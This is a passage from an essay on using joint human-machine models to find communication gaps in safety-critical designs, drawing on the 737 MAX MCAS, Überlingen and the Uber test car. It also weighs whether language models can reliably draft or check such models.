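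The main danger is that a draft will repeat the omissions in its sources. For example, a language model given only the 737 MAX crew manual would probably have left out MCAS. A draft can also include a plausible step that operators never perform, or a display they do not have. An invented display is especially harmful when looking for communication gaps, because it makes a missing message appear to reach the operators.

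A language model could instead provide a second check by looking for gaps in a model that a person has built. Researchers could test this by removing known messages from a set of designs, then counting how many of the resulting gaps the language model finds and how many false ones it reports. The designs would have to be new, because its training data may include accounts of famous accidents such as Überlingen, and it could reproduce what they say went wrong.

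### Is a flawed model still worth building?

Defenders of joint models can accept much of this criticism. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu argue that failures in human-operated systems are hard to anticipate because the parts interact in unexpected ways, so analysts need help examining the possible combinations. Stanton quotes the statistician George Box's remark that "all models are wrong, but some are useful". On this view, a model is useful if it leads designers to ask the right question while they can still change the design cheaply.

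When a model reveals a gap, the designers can check the finding against the drawings without trusting the model. This defence of the model is weaker if it raises more questions than they have time to check. The Hawk study produced 137 risks, and a team with time to investigate ten of them needs some way to choose which ten.

This kind of modelling fails if the model reveals no communication gaps and the designers take that as proof of safety. They would then be assuming that everything in the model is right, including the response times, the machine's behaviour and the list of messages. A falsely reassuring model could be worse than none, because it might lead them to cancel a simulator test that would have exposed the problem.

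A rough model might have been enough for the Uber car. Before the first test drive, an analyst could have listed what the operator needed to know to decide when to brake, including any obstacle that the car had detected but would not brake for. The engineers knew that they had disabled the emergency braking, and could have checked in minutes whether anything in the car would warn the operator about such an obstacle.
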